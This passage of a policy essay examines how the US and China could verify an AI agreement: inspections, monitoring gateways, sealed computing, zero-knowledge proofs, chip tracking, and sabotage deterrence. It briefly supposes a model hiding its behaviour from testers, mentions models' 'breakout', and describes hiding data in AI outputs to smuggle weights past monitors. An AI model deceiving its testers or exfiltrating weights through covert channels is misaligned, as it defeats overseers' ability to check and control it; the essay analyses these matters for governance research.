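The governments would also have to decide who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, using a database compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 4.9 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of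 the time.

The best-known example of two countries inspecting each other is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would probably be checked in the same way. If dozens of countries joined, inspections by a neutral body would be more practical than having every country inspect the others, and the findings would be harder to dismiss as political.

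The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 come from bilateral treaties. The examples Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the pattern may reflect those two governments more than bilateral treaties in general. In an AI agreement, such clauses could, for example, bar an operator from hiding its cooling equipment from satellites.

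Inspectors from an institution used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by another party to an agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new international organisation that would monitor computing continuously and visit a site when something looked wrong. Unusual data would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to demand inspections of countries with powerful protectors. Washington and Beijing would be less reluctant to accuse each other, but they might still welcome an automatic trigger because an inspection that nobody had requested would be less insulting.

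Staffing inspections could be difficult because frontier AI companies would also want to hire people who can recognise a suspicious training run. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at those companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Prototypes and money in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Technical AI verification, the field that would have to build these tools, is tiny. The Institute for Progress wrote in August that barely 50 people worldwide were working on it, even by optimistic measures, and that most of the promising technologies had no working prototype.

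The engineering firm Amodo Design says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building one of the most advanced pilots, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. Another team has designed a gateway that would record all the data entering and leaving a cluster of AI computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

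The startup Lucid Computing is preparing a more adversarial test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, with 16 H100 chips that also do the institute's ordinary work. The verification equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will try to defeat it, using a plan that Lucid won't see beforehand, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed.

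One of the project's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. This would be useful for a first version, but a government that had to account for 99 percent of a country's computing would need a far more accurate estimate. Lucid Computing says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". It also reports that Amodo Design, which tracks progress in the field, found the algorithms for recomputation well advanced but graded the security of the checking computers, the installation of network taps and physical security as not on track. Nobody had yet started attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses.

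The cost of hardware is a major obstacle to building prototypes. The Institute for Progress says that an advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for this work might cost tens of millions. It wants CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would share equipment and award prizes. In the most ambitious contest it proposes, teams would make mock agreements about their computers and win money for cheating undetected or for catching other teams cheating. The institute also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund complete prototypes.

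Some public money has already gone into the field. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a 2025 report on tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, which is cited in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). A full system would cost much more than these projects, but little compared with the data centres it monitors. Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* plan estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya thinks the added cost must be below 10 percent to be politically feasible, and ideally below 1 percent, but none of these figures comes from a working system.

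### Seeing into one's own companies

A government cannot make a credible declaration if it does not know what its own companies are doing. To comply with the example rule, the US government would have to know about every large training run before it started. American companies have almost no legal duty to disclose how they divide their computing power between training, experiments and serving customers, according to the Institute for Progress.

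If an American company exceeded the limit without telling Washington and Chinese inspectors found out, they would have trouble telling whether the US government had lied or had not known. Beijing has more power over its companies, but American inspectors would face the same problem if a Chinese company hid a training run from its regulators.

Existing laws cover only part of what a declaration would need. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models they use internally. But neither would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' breakout in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require confidential reports on the risks of internal models and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. The example rule would also need companies to report large training runs in advance.

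Somebody would have to check those reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have some reporting requirements for AI developers, but says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier AI companies, where they could follow major research projects and the use of unreleased models. They could also compare a company's training notices with what its chips were doing. The US government could start this without waiting for China or new verification devices, because it can use the law at home to demand records and punish false ones.

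## Checking without giving away secrets

A Chinese inspector inside an American AI company would see the same things as a CAISI employee stationed there, but would report them to Beijing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk of exposing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. They say fear of cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are so rare, because a government could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Governments often refuse because the inspectors would learn too much about other things.

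### A floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman's model has one government that might arm and another that wants to be sure it doesn't. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. But it must not teach the monitoring government so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so inspections can support a deal only if:

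least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness the inspected side can safely bear

If both governments have made a promise, this has to hold for each of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 6 points by secretly breaking the rule on 30 days' notice of large training runs and lose 10 if caught. It no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent (6 ÷ 10). Suppose also that the agreement is worth 4 points to the inspecting government, and that enough access to catch every violation would give it secrets worth 5 if it exploited them. If the leaks grow in proportion to the chance of detection, the secrets become worth more than the agreement above 80 percent (4 ÷ 5). The two governments can therefore agree on any level of access that puts the chance of detection between 60 and 80 percent.

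Now suppose that the army also uses the data centres, so full access would expose secrets worth 10. The ceiling falls to 40 percent (4 ÷ 10) while the floor stays at 60, so no deal is possible. A compromise at 50 percent would give too little access to deter cheating and too much to be safe.

If the inspections needed to detect cheating would reveal too many secrets, governments can make a deal possible in two ways. They can find a method of inspection that leaks less, so the inspected government can safely allow more access. Or the monitoring government can gather enough information with its own satellites and spies to do without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections leaked nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected government could keep adding access until detection was nearly certain.

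### The historical evidence and its critics

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could monitor, but not aircraft or armies. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because the same factories could make civilian and military planes, and Britain opposed inspections. The Admiralty admitted in a 1932 memorandum that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped relying on Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

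No deal was possible with Iraq after 1991. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no forbidden weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and guarded his life. But the United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. Gregory Koblentz found plenty of evidence that Saddam feared for his own safety, and none for the common view that he was trying to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman rely on this research to reject that view.

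In the 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles failed before producing a treaty in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. The treaty allowed much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some violations might have escaped notice, but both governments thought the risk acceptable.

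The missile treaty also gives some support to scholars who see politics as the main obstacle to verification. Soviet leaders accepted inspections largely because they had decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, not vital secrets. Allan Krass had argued in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI that technology had solved many verification problems and that the most serious ones left were political.

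*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about the floor. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban also emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so anyone who wanted to block a ban could assume the worst.

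Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents are powerful only because thorough inspections are usually too dangerous to accept. If governments could allow such inspections, these opponents would have little to complain about. That is plausible for missiles, but even unlimited access would leave some doubt about AI for now, because much of the equipment for checking training runs is at most a prototype.

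Other scholars question whether governments want restraint at all. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage over the rival as one of three purposes of negotiations, alongside disarmament and stability. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) argues that scholars should ask why adversaries negotiate before asking how they can share information safely. This objection is especially strong for AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, weapons are a waste that both sides would gladly avoid, but a frontier AI model also earns money and speeds up research. Governments would give up much less under a rule that only requires notice than under a limit, although Daley doubts that a country expecting a lasting monopoly would agree even to give notice.

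### What an AI inspection could leak

An inspector checking a training log could come away with at least six kinds of secret.

| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying the snapshots saved for a recomputation check | The country that is behind, which could run the model at once |
| Algorithms | Reading the training code | Mostly the country that is behind, though American companies could learn from Chinese ones that manage with fewer chips |
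| Chip counts | Counting racks or reading inventories | The United States, since public sources reveal more about American sites than Chinese ones |
| Site layout | Walking past the power supply, cooling and guards | Anyone planning sabotage or an air strike |
| Software flaws | Noting which programs and versions the site runs | The country with better hackers, or criminals if the notes leak |
| Military uses | Seeing which machines are set apart, and for whom | The country whose armed forces depend less on AI |

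A Chinese chip inventory would show the United States which restricted chips had got through its export controls. Declaring chip counts would therefore have a drawback for China that it would not have for the United States, even though the counts seem harmless compared with model weights.

Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal secrets when combined. Daley points out that routine reports might together show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can store such reports and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side's politicians will then demand more access. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes cheating easier to detect.

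### Showing inspectors less

The oldest remedy is managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see once they are inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host facing a short-notice inspection may cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. A data centre could do the same with a few hours' disruption. If 5 of its 50 halls held undeclared chips and inspectors could pick 10 halls, they would have a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of the 5. But they would also see inside 10 halls, and they couldn't tell whether a covered rack hid a customer's secrets or a violation. There is little experience to go on, because no country requested one of these short-notice inspections in the convention's first 25 years.

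An information barrier goes further by replacing the inspector's observations with a device's, as the missile sensor did. The device takes a measurement inside a closed box, compares it with an agreed limit, shows yes or no, and erases the measurement. In a data centre, it might show whether the chips' electricity use matched the declared work.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor inside a sealed computer to answer questions that are too complicated for a sensor. The auditor reads the developer's files, answers the other side's true-or-false questions and signs the results cryptographically. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, so stealing them this way would take about 100 billion sessions. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a data centre works for the army,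 so the host would have to approve each question as well as the total number. One version also shows some of the files to the company that supplies the auditor's AI model. If that company were American or Chinese, the other country would find it hard to accept.

### Hardware that both sides can examine

The host will worry that a monitoring device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors will worry that it always reports compliance. For simple electronics, they could build a batch together and let each side take a few at random to dismantle. Advanced chips are too complex for this. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways of checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or production, and found that no single technique gives enough protection. For example, an attacker could alter the behaviour of individual transistors,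 which no software update would fix.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids the problem by letting each government use its own chips and watch the other's. Say Chinese inspectors are monitoring an American data centre. Outgoing data first passes through a filter that overwrites the parts of each message where the operator could hide information. The filter needs random numbers that neither side controls, so each side commits to a number, then both reveal them and the filter combines the two. A processor that the inspectors trust then hashes the data and sends them only the hashes. Passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the Americans can confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else.

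Nobody has built the whole device yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Faster equipment for similar jobs already exists. The bigger problem is that the operator could still hide information in the AI's answers, at roughly 0.1 bits per token. In a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips, that would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible could remove most of the room for hiding information, but until then the design protects the host's secrets better than it protects the inspectors from deception.

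### Sealed computers and mathematical proofs

Inspectors may also want to test a model without seeing its weights. In a sealed computing environment, the chip keeps data encrypted and out of the operator's reach while working on it. The chip also signs a statement called an attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes this as a way to prove to outsiders that the chip is genuine and to show what code it is running. The developer and the foreign testers first agree on a test program. Once they have checked the attestation, the developer loads the weights and the testers load the questions. Both sides see the scores, but neither sees what the other loaded.

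Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic in which all participants could inspect the code before running it on each other's private data. The slowdown can be small; in 2024 the company Phala Network measured less than 7 percent for typical language-model queries on an H100. But the scheme relies on a secret key inside the chip, so Chinese officials would have to trust an American manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart add that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the state that owns the data centre has time to take the chips apart.

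Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the manufacturer. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first commits to the weights with a short fingerprint, much like a hash, and writes the calculation as a huge set of equations. The checker then sends random challenges that the developer can answer consistently only if the equations hold. For example, if the developer claims that a billion numbers add up to a certain total, about 30 rounds of challenges will almost always expose a false total.

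Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took over 13 minutes on one chip. Proving one step of a simple kind of fine-tuning took about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the example site could reach the training limit in 145 days but would need about 400 years to produce the proof.

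Proofs about finished models are becoming more practical. The company Attestable says it can certify 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, although Xia and colleagues caution that such figures are not directly comparable. Another system proves that a saved model reaches a claimed score on questions the auditor chose, and the work this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took. That would help confirm the result of a safety test but not compliance with a limit on training compute, and no proof would cover undeclared chips.

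The two governments need more protection for some secrets than for others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a scheme that works for road traffic statistics may be useless for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Managed access may be enough for counting chips in a commercial data centre, but protecting model weights probably requires a design like Cankaya's, in which confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted.

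### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

American lawmakers want chips to support a much simpler check of roughly where they are. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The chip therefore can't be in China. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is doing. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips to stop smuggling, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as undermining export controls.

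On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, its weaker chip for the Chinese market. The US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would allow H20 sales again. The regulator cited American calls for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

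Later events made the suspicion harder to dispel. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. In December Nvidia said it was developing location software that customers could choose to install. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

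The bill has become less strict. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a mechanism and lets it choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that a smuggler could move the chips before a regularly scheduled audit. In late 2026 Congress was considering including the bill in its annual defence legislation. Support for tracking may grow after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place (ChinaTechNews, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of chips being diverted.

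Location checks and backdoors are different things, but they need some of the same parts. The chip must hold a key that its owner can't read, answer messages from a computer that somebody else runs, and use software that the owner can't change. A Chinese engineer could test the chip for years and still not know whether the next software update would add a way to shut it down. American researchers have published designs for chips that would openly include such a feature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes circuits that would let a chip work only while it had a valid licence. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

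The US government would be just as suspicious of a Huawei-made monitor in an American data centre, having already paid phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment. The splitters and paired random numbers in the fingerprinting design would let the owner see what a monitor sends, but both governments would have to agree to install the monitors. The Chip Security Act requires no such agreement, and China would get no information about American chips in return. If Chinese companies respond by buying more of Huawei's chips, the United States will know less about the chips they use.

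## Using what has been learned: exploit, warn or keep quiet

Governments resist inspections because of what a rival might do with the knowledge, and a rival could use what it learns from spies or from testing their models in the same ways. Suppose an American agency learns that a Chinese company protects its network so badly that an intruder could copy the weights of its best unreleased model, and that the model has begun to hide its behaviour from the company's testers. Exploiting China's vulnerabilities, which Jeannette Chu discussed in a remark reported by Chow, is only one of the things Washington could do next.

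### Six choices

| Choice | What the discoverer may gain | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the weakness | A copy of the model, or a delay to the rival's programme | Retaliation, and losing the access once the rival notices |
| Fix the same fault at home | Safer companies, at little diplomatic cost | Sudden changes at every American company may point the rival to its own fault |
| Warn the rival | A smaller chance of an accident or theft that spreads | Exposing a source and helping a competitor |
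| Tell allies or the public | Others can protect themselves | Criminals may use the fault before anyone repairs it |
| Bargain | A concession in return for the details | The rival may see blackmail, and find the fault without help |
| Stay silent | The source stays safe and the other choices stay open | The danger remains |

A government can combine several of these responses, but the order matters. If it copies the weights and then warns the company, it is effectively confessing to the copying. It should nearly always fix the fault at home first, because developers in both countries use similar methods and often the same software.

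The best choice depends mainly on whom the weakness could hurt. If a Chinese company's training code wastes half its computing power, only the company and its government suffer, and Washington loses nothing by keeping quiet. A model that deceives its testers could do damage in any country where people use it. If the company's network is badly protected, a criminal gang could copy the model's weights and use it to attack American hospitals. An American agency that leaves the hole open for its own use is therefore betting that nobody else will find it. Countries that don't know about the hole share that risk but get none of the intelligence.

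The recipient also has to believe the warning. A message from the US government that a Chinese model is too dangerous to release would benefit American companies even if it were false. The Chinese company would take it more seriously if it came with a test the company could run itself.

### When restraint pays

A government that exploits a weakness today may lose the rival's cooperation tomorrow. A simple model shows when that prospect is enough to hold it back. Let g be the gain from exploiting the weakness once, and v the value, in each period, of the openness that the rival currently allows, such as talks, shared test results or inspections. Let q be the chance that the rival finds out and ends this openness for good. Finally, let d be the weight that the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. The openness it stands to lose is worth:

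vd + vd² + vd³ + … = v × d/(1 − d)

Restraint is worthwhile when q × v × d/(1 − d) is at least g. The table shows the largest gain a government should be willing to give up when v is 1.

| Weight on the next period (d) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the chance of being caught is even, a patient government (d = 0.9) should leave the weakness alone unless exploiting it is worth more than four and a half periods of openness. For a less patient government (d = 0.5), the threshold is half a period.

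Fast progress in AI can lower d, because d includes the chance that there will be a next period worth caring about. If a government values next year at 90 percent of this year but sees a 40 percent chance each year that someone will win the AI contest permanently, its d falls to 0.54. At q = 0.5, the threshold then drops from 4.5 to about 0.6. Openness may also become more valuable when information goes out of date quickly, but v would have to rise nearly eightfold to offset the lower d.

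*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related reason for pessimism by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile only if the prize is at least:

[I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of working, and 910 when it has a one in ten chance. The prospect of retaliation therefore keeps both sides patient. In the paper's AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. A government that believes this has little reason to protect a relationship it expects to end with the race.

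The model also implies that little restrains Washington and Beijing at present, because v is small when they have only a few meetings and an incident channel that may not be working yet. Restraint is easier when the weakness threatens everyone. If stealing the AI model is worth 2, but leaving the weakness open carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 30 for the thief, the net gain is minus 1. Even a government that cared nothing about future relations would then have reason to warn the company, provided it trusted its own estimate of the danger.

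### A committee for software flaws

American agencies already make this kind of decision about ordinary software. When the NSA finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program, it can keep quiet and use the flaw for spying, or it can tell the maker, who will repair it and so protect both Americans and their adversaries.

The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a security flaw the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The board that weighs the cases includes agencies responsible for protection, along with the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House, so the people who want to use a flaw don't decide alone. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities"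 under the rule. Outsiders can't check how often the board decides correctly, because the flaws it keeps are secret. But the Carnegie Endowment (2017) welcomed the release of the charter, which at least made the criteria and participants public.

Keeping a flaw secret can also do harm. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to concern about classified American hacking tools that the government had lost and attackers had then used around the world. The best known, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had kept to itself for years. After the tool leaked in April 2017, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Using a tool can reveal the flaw even if the tool never leaks. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates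 the repair of software flaws, points out that others may observe the attack. This risk corresponds to q in the model, except that here anyone who notices the attack can also learn how to exploit the flaw.

A similar board could decide what to do about weaknesses in foreign AI. Intelligence agencies would argue for keeping access to a badly protected laboratory, and someone responsible for banks and hospitals should be there to explain what would happen if criminals also got in. CAISI could judge how dangerous the laboratory's model was.

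But the software process depends on a maker who can be trusted with the information and knows how to repair the fault. Both conditions may fail here. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. If the weakness lay in software that American laboratories also used, Chinese agencies might be able to exploit it before a repair was ready. There may also be no known way to repair a model that deceives its testers.

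### Locks for Soviet warheads

In the early 1960s the United States deliberately helped the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons under control. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have destroyed an American city, so better Soviet safeguards were in Washington's interest. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, to stop anyone without the code from setting them off. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Michigan, hoping that Soviet officials would copy it. Ding (2024) notes in *Keep your enemies safer* that the two countries cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War.

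The speech revealed very little. A Soviet engineer who learned that American warheads had coded locks didn't learn how to build a better warhead or open an American lock. McNaughton also didn't have to say what Washington knew about Soviet safeguards. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own, but it is hard to tell how much the American example contributed.

Sharing the locks themselves proved harder. When Chinese scientists asked about them in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, partly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, but Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch. Chinese officials had a similar worry about Nvidia's H20 chip.

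For AI, the precedent suggests sharing a principle and letting the rival build its own version. American officials could publicly recommend limiting how fast data can leave any server that holds model weights, which makes stealing a large model much slower, without mentioning the Chinese company whose network prompted the advice. The company might ignore general advice, but the attempt would have almost no downside. Teaching a rival to control a deceptive model would be harder, because officials don't yet have a working method to describe, as Kennedy's officials did with their lock.

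### Accusing a rival without exposing the source

How a government learned about a weakness limits what it can say. If CAISI finds a fault in an open-weight model, it can publish the test, and anyone can repeat it. But if an engineer at the model's developer reported the fault, even a vague public accusation may lead the company to ask who knew. A private warning is no safer for the engineer, because it goes to the people best placed to identify the source.

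Governments therefore often withhold the evidence that would convince others. When the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, it said it could not share everything it knew because it had to protect its sources, and several independent security experts doubted the accusation. The United States did release its evidence in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. At the United Nations, it played recordings of the fighter pilot's radio messages, which a Japanese listening post had intercepted. The recordings were persuasive, but they also showed Moscow which messages Japan could hear.

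Sometimes a government can find a second source that it is willing to reveal. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They had found it by tapping American diplomatic cables, which they could hardly admit to Washington, so they got another copy from a telegraph office in Mexico City and handed that over. An agency that learns of a fault from a spy in a Chinese laboratory could likewise look for it in the laboratory's released models, then publish only what it finds there.

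This may help explain why American accusations about AI have focused on distillation. Much of the evidence comes from the servers of American companies, so officials can name the Chinese firms and the models they targeted without endangering an informant. Public accusations are therefore a poor guide to what worries the agencies most.

### Threatening sabotage

A government could also use what it learns to decide when to attack. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear power. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, so they would sabotage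 its AI project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should try to dominate the others.

Sabotage would begin with covert interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that fully automated AI research should be a line that rivals do not cross. They think a state is most likely to leap ahead, or lose control of what it has built, by having large numbers of AI systems design their own successors.

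Deterrence of this kind requires unusually good information. The threatening state has to know whether AI systems or people are doing the research inside a company, how quickly the research is progressing and which computers it runs on. It has to learn this before the project succeeds, and then find out whether the sabotage worked. Satellites and chip counts can help locate the computers, but the rest has to come from insiders, stolen files or inspections.

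The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to superintelligence deterrence is that states may misread or miss each other's AI progress (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance. Or they might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in January 2025. Monitoring several laboratories at several sites would stretch any intelligence service. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

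The line is hard to draw even with good information. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated bit by bit, and no single step seems worth a war. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis adds that the proposal is partly circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a state needs something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

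Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. A developer whose training run was spoiled could go back to the last good copy of the weights. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. The victim might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which would make Beijing hesitate to wreck an American data centre. Deterrence also fails if giving up is as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*,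 by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025).

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on each other and consider sabotage whatever anyone proposes, so it is better to discuss the lines in advance and agree on a ladder of responses. The lines can be somewhat vague, in their view, since the United States has threatened to answer cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without ever specifying how much damage would be too much. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also say that deterrence can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because it makes the riskiest methods more expensive, and that sabotage sets a project back whether or not the saboteur is identified.

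The last reply is only partly right. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and a developer whose training run crashes for no apparent reason may blame a faulty chip. Their point about the race is stronger, though a declared policy of sabotage would give both sides more reason to hide and protect their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to block covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states would have only the threat of missiles left. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of detecting either activity, but states would have to give up much useful AI to stay behind such a line.

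### Can clarity prevent an attack?

In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps expects attacks to become less likely if rivals can see more of each other's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She proposes fast progress that rivals can observe, to shorten the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Governments could keep their models secret but gradually reveal other information, such as their energy use, as trust grew.

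Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might play out, and if both sides' systems predicted roughly the same consequences, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. She concedes that the systems could repeat the same wrong assumptions, and that a government that opens up first may lose out if the other stays secretive. Her estimate that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away already looks long. If AGI arrived sooner, there would be less of the ambiguity she fears, but governments would also have less time to build the openness her argument depends on.

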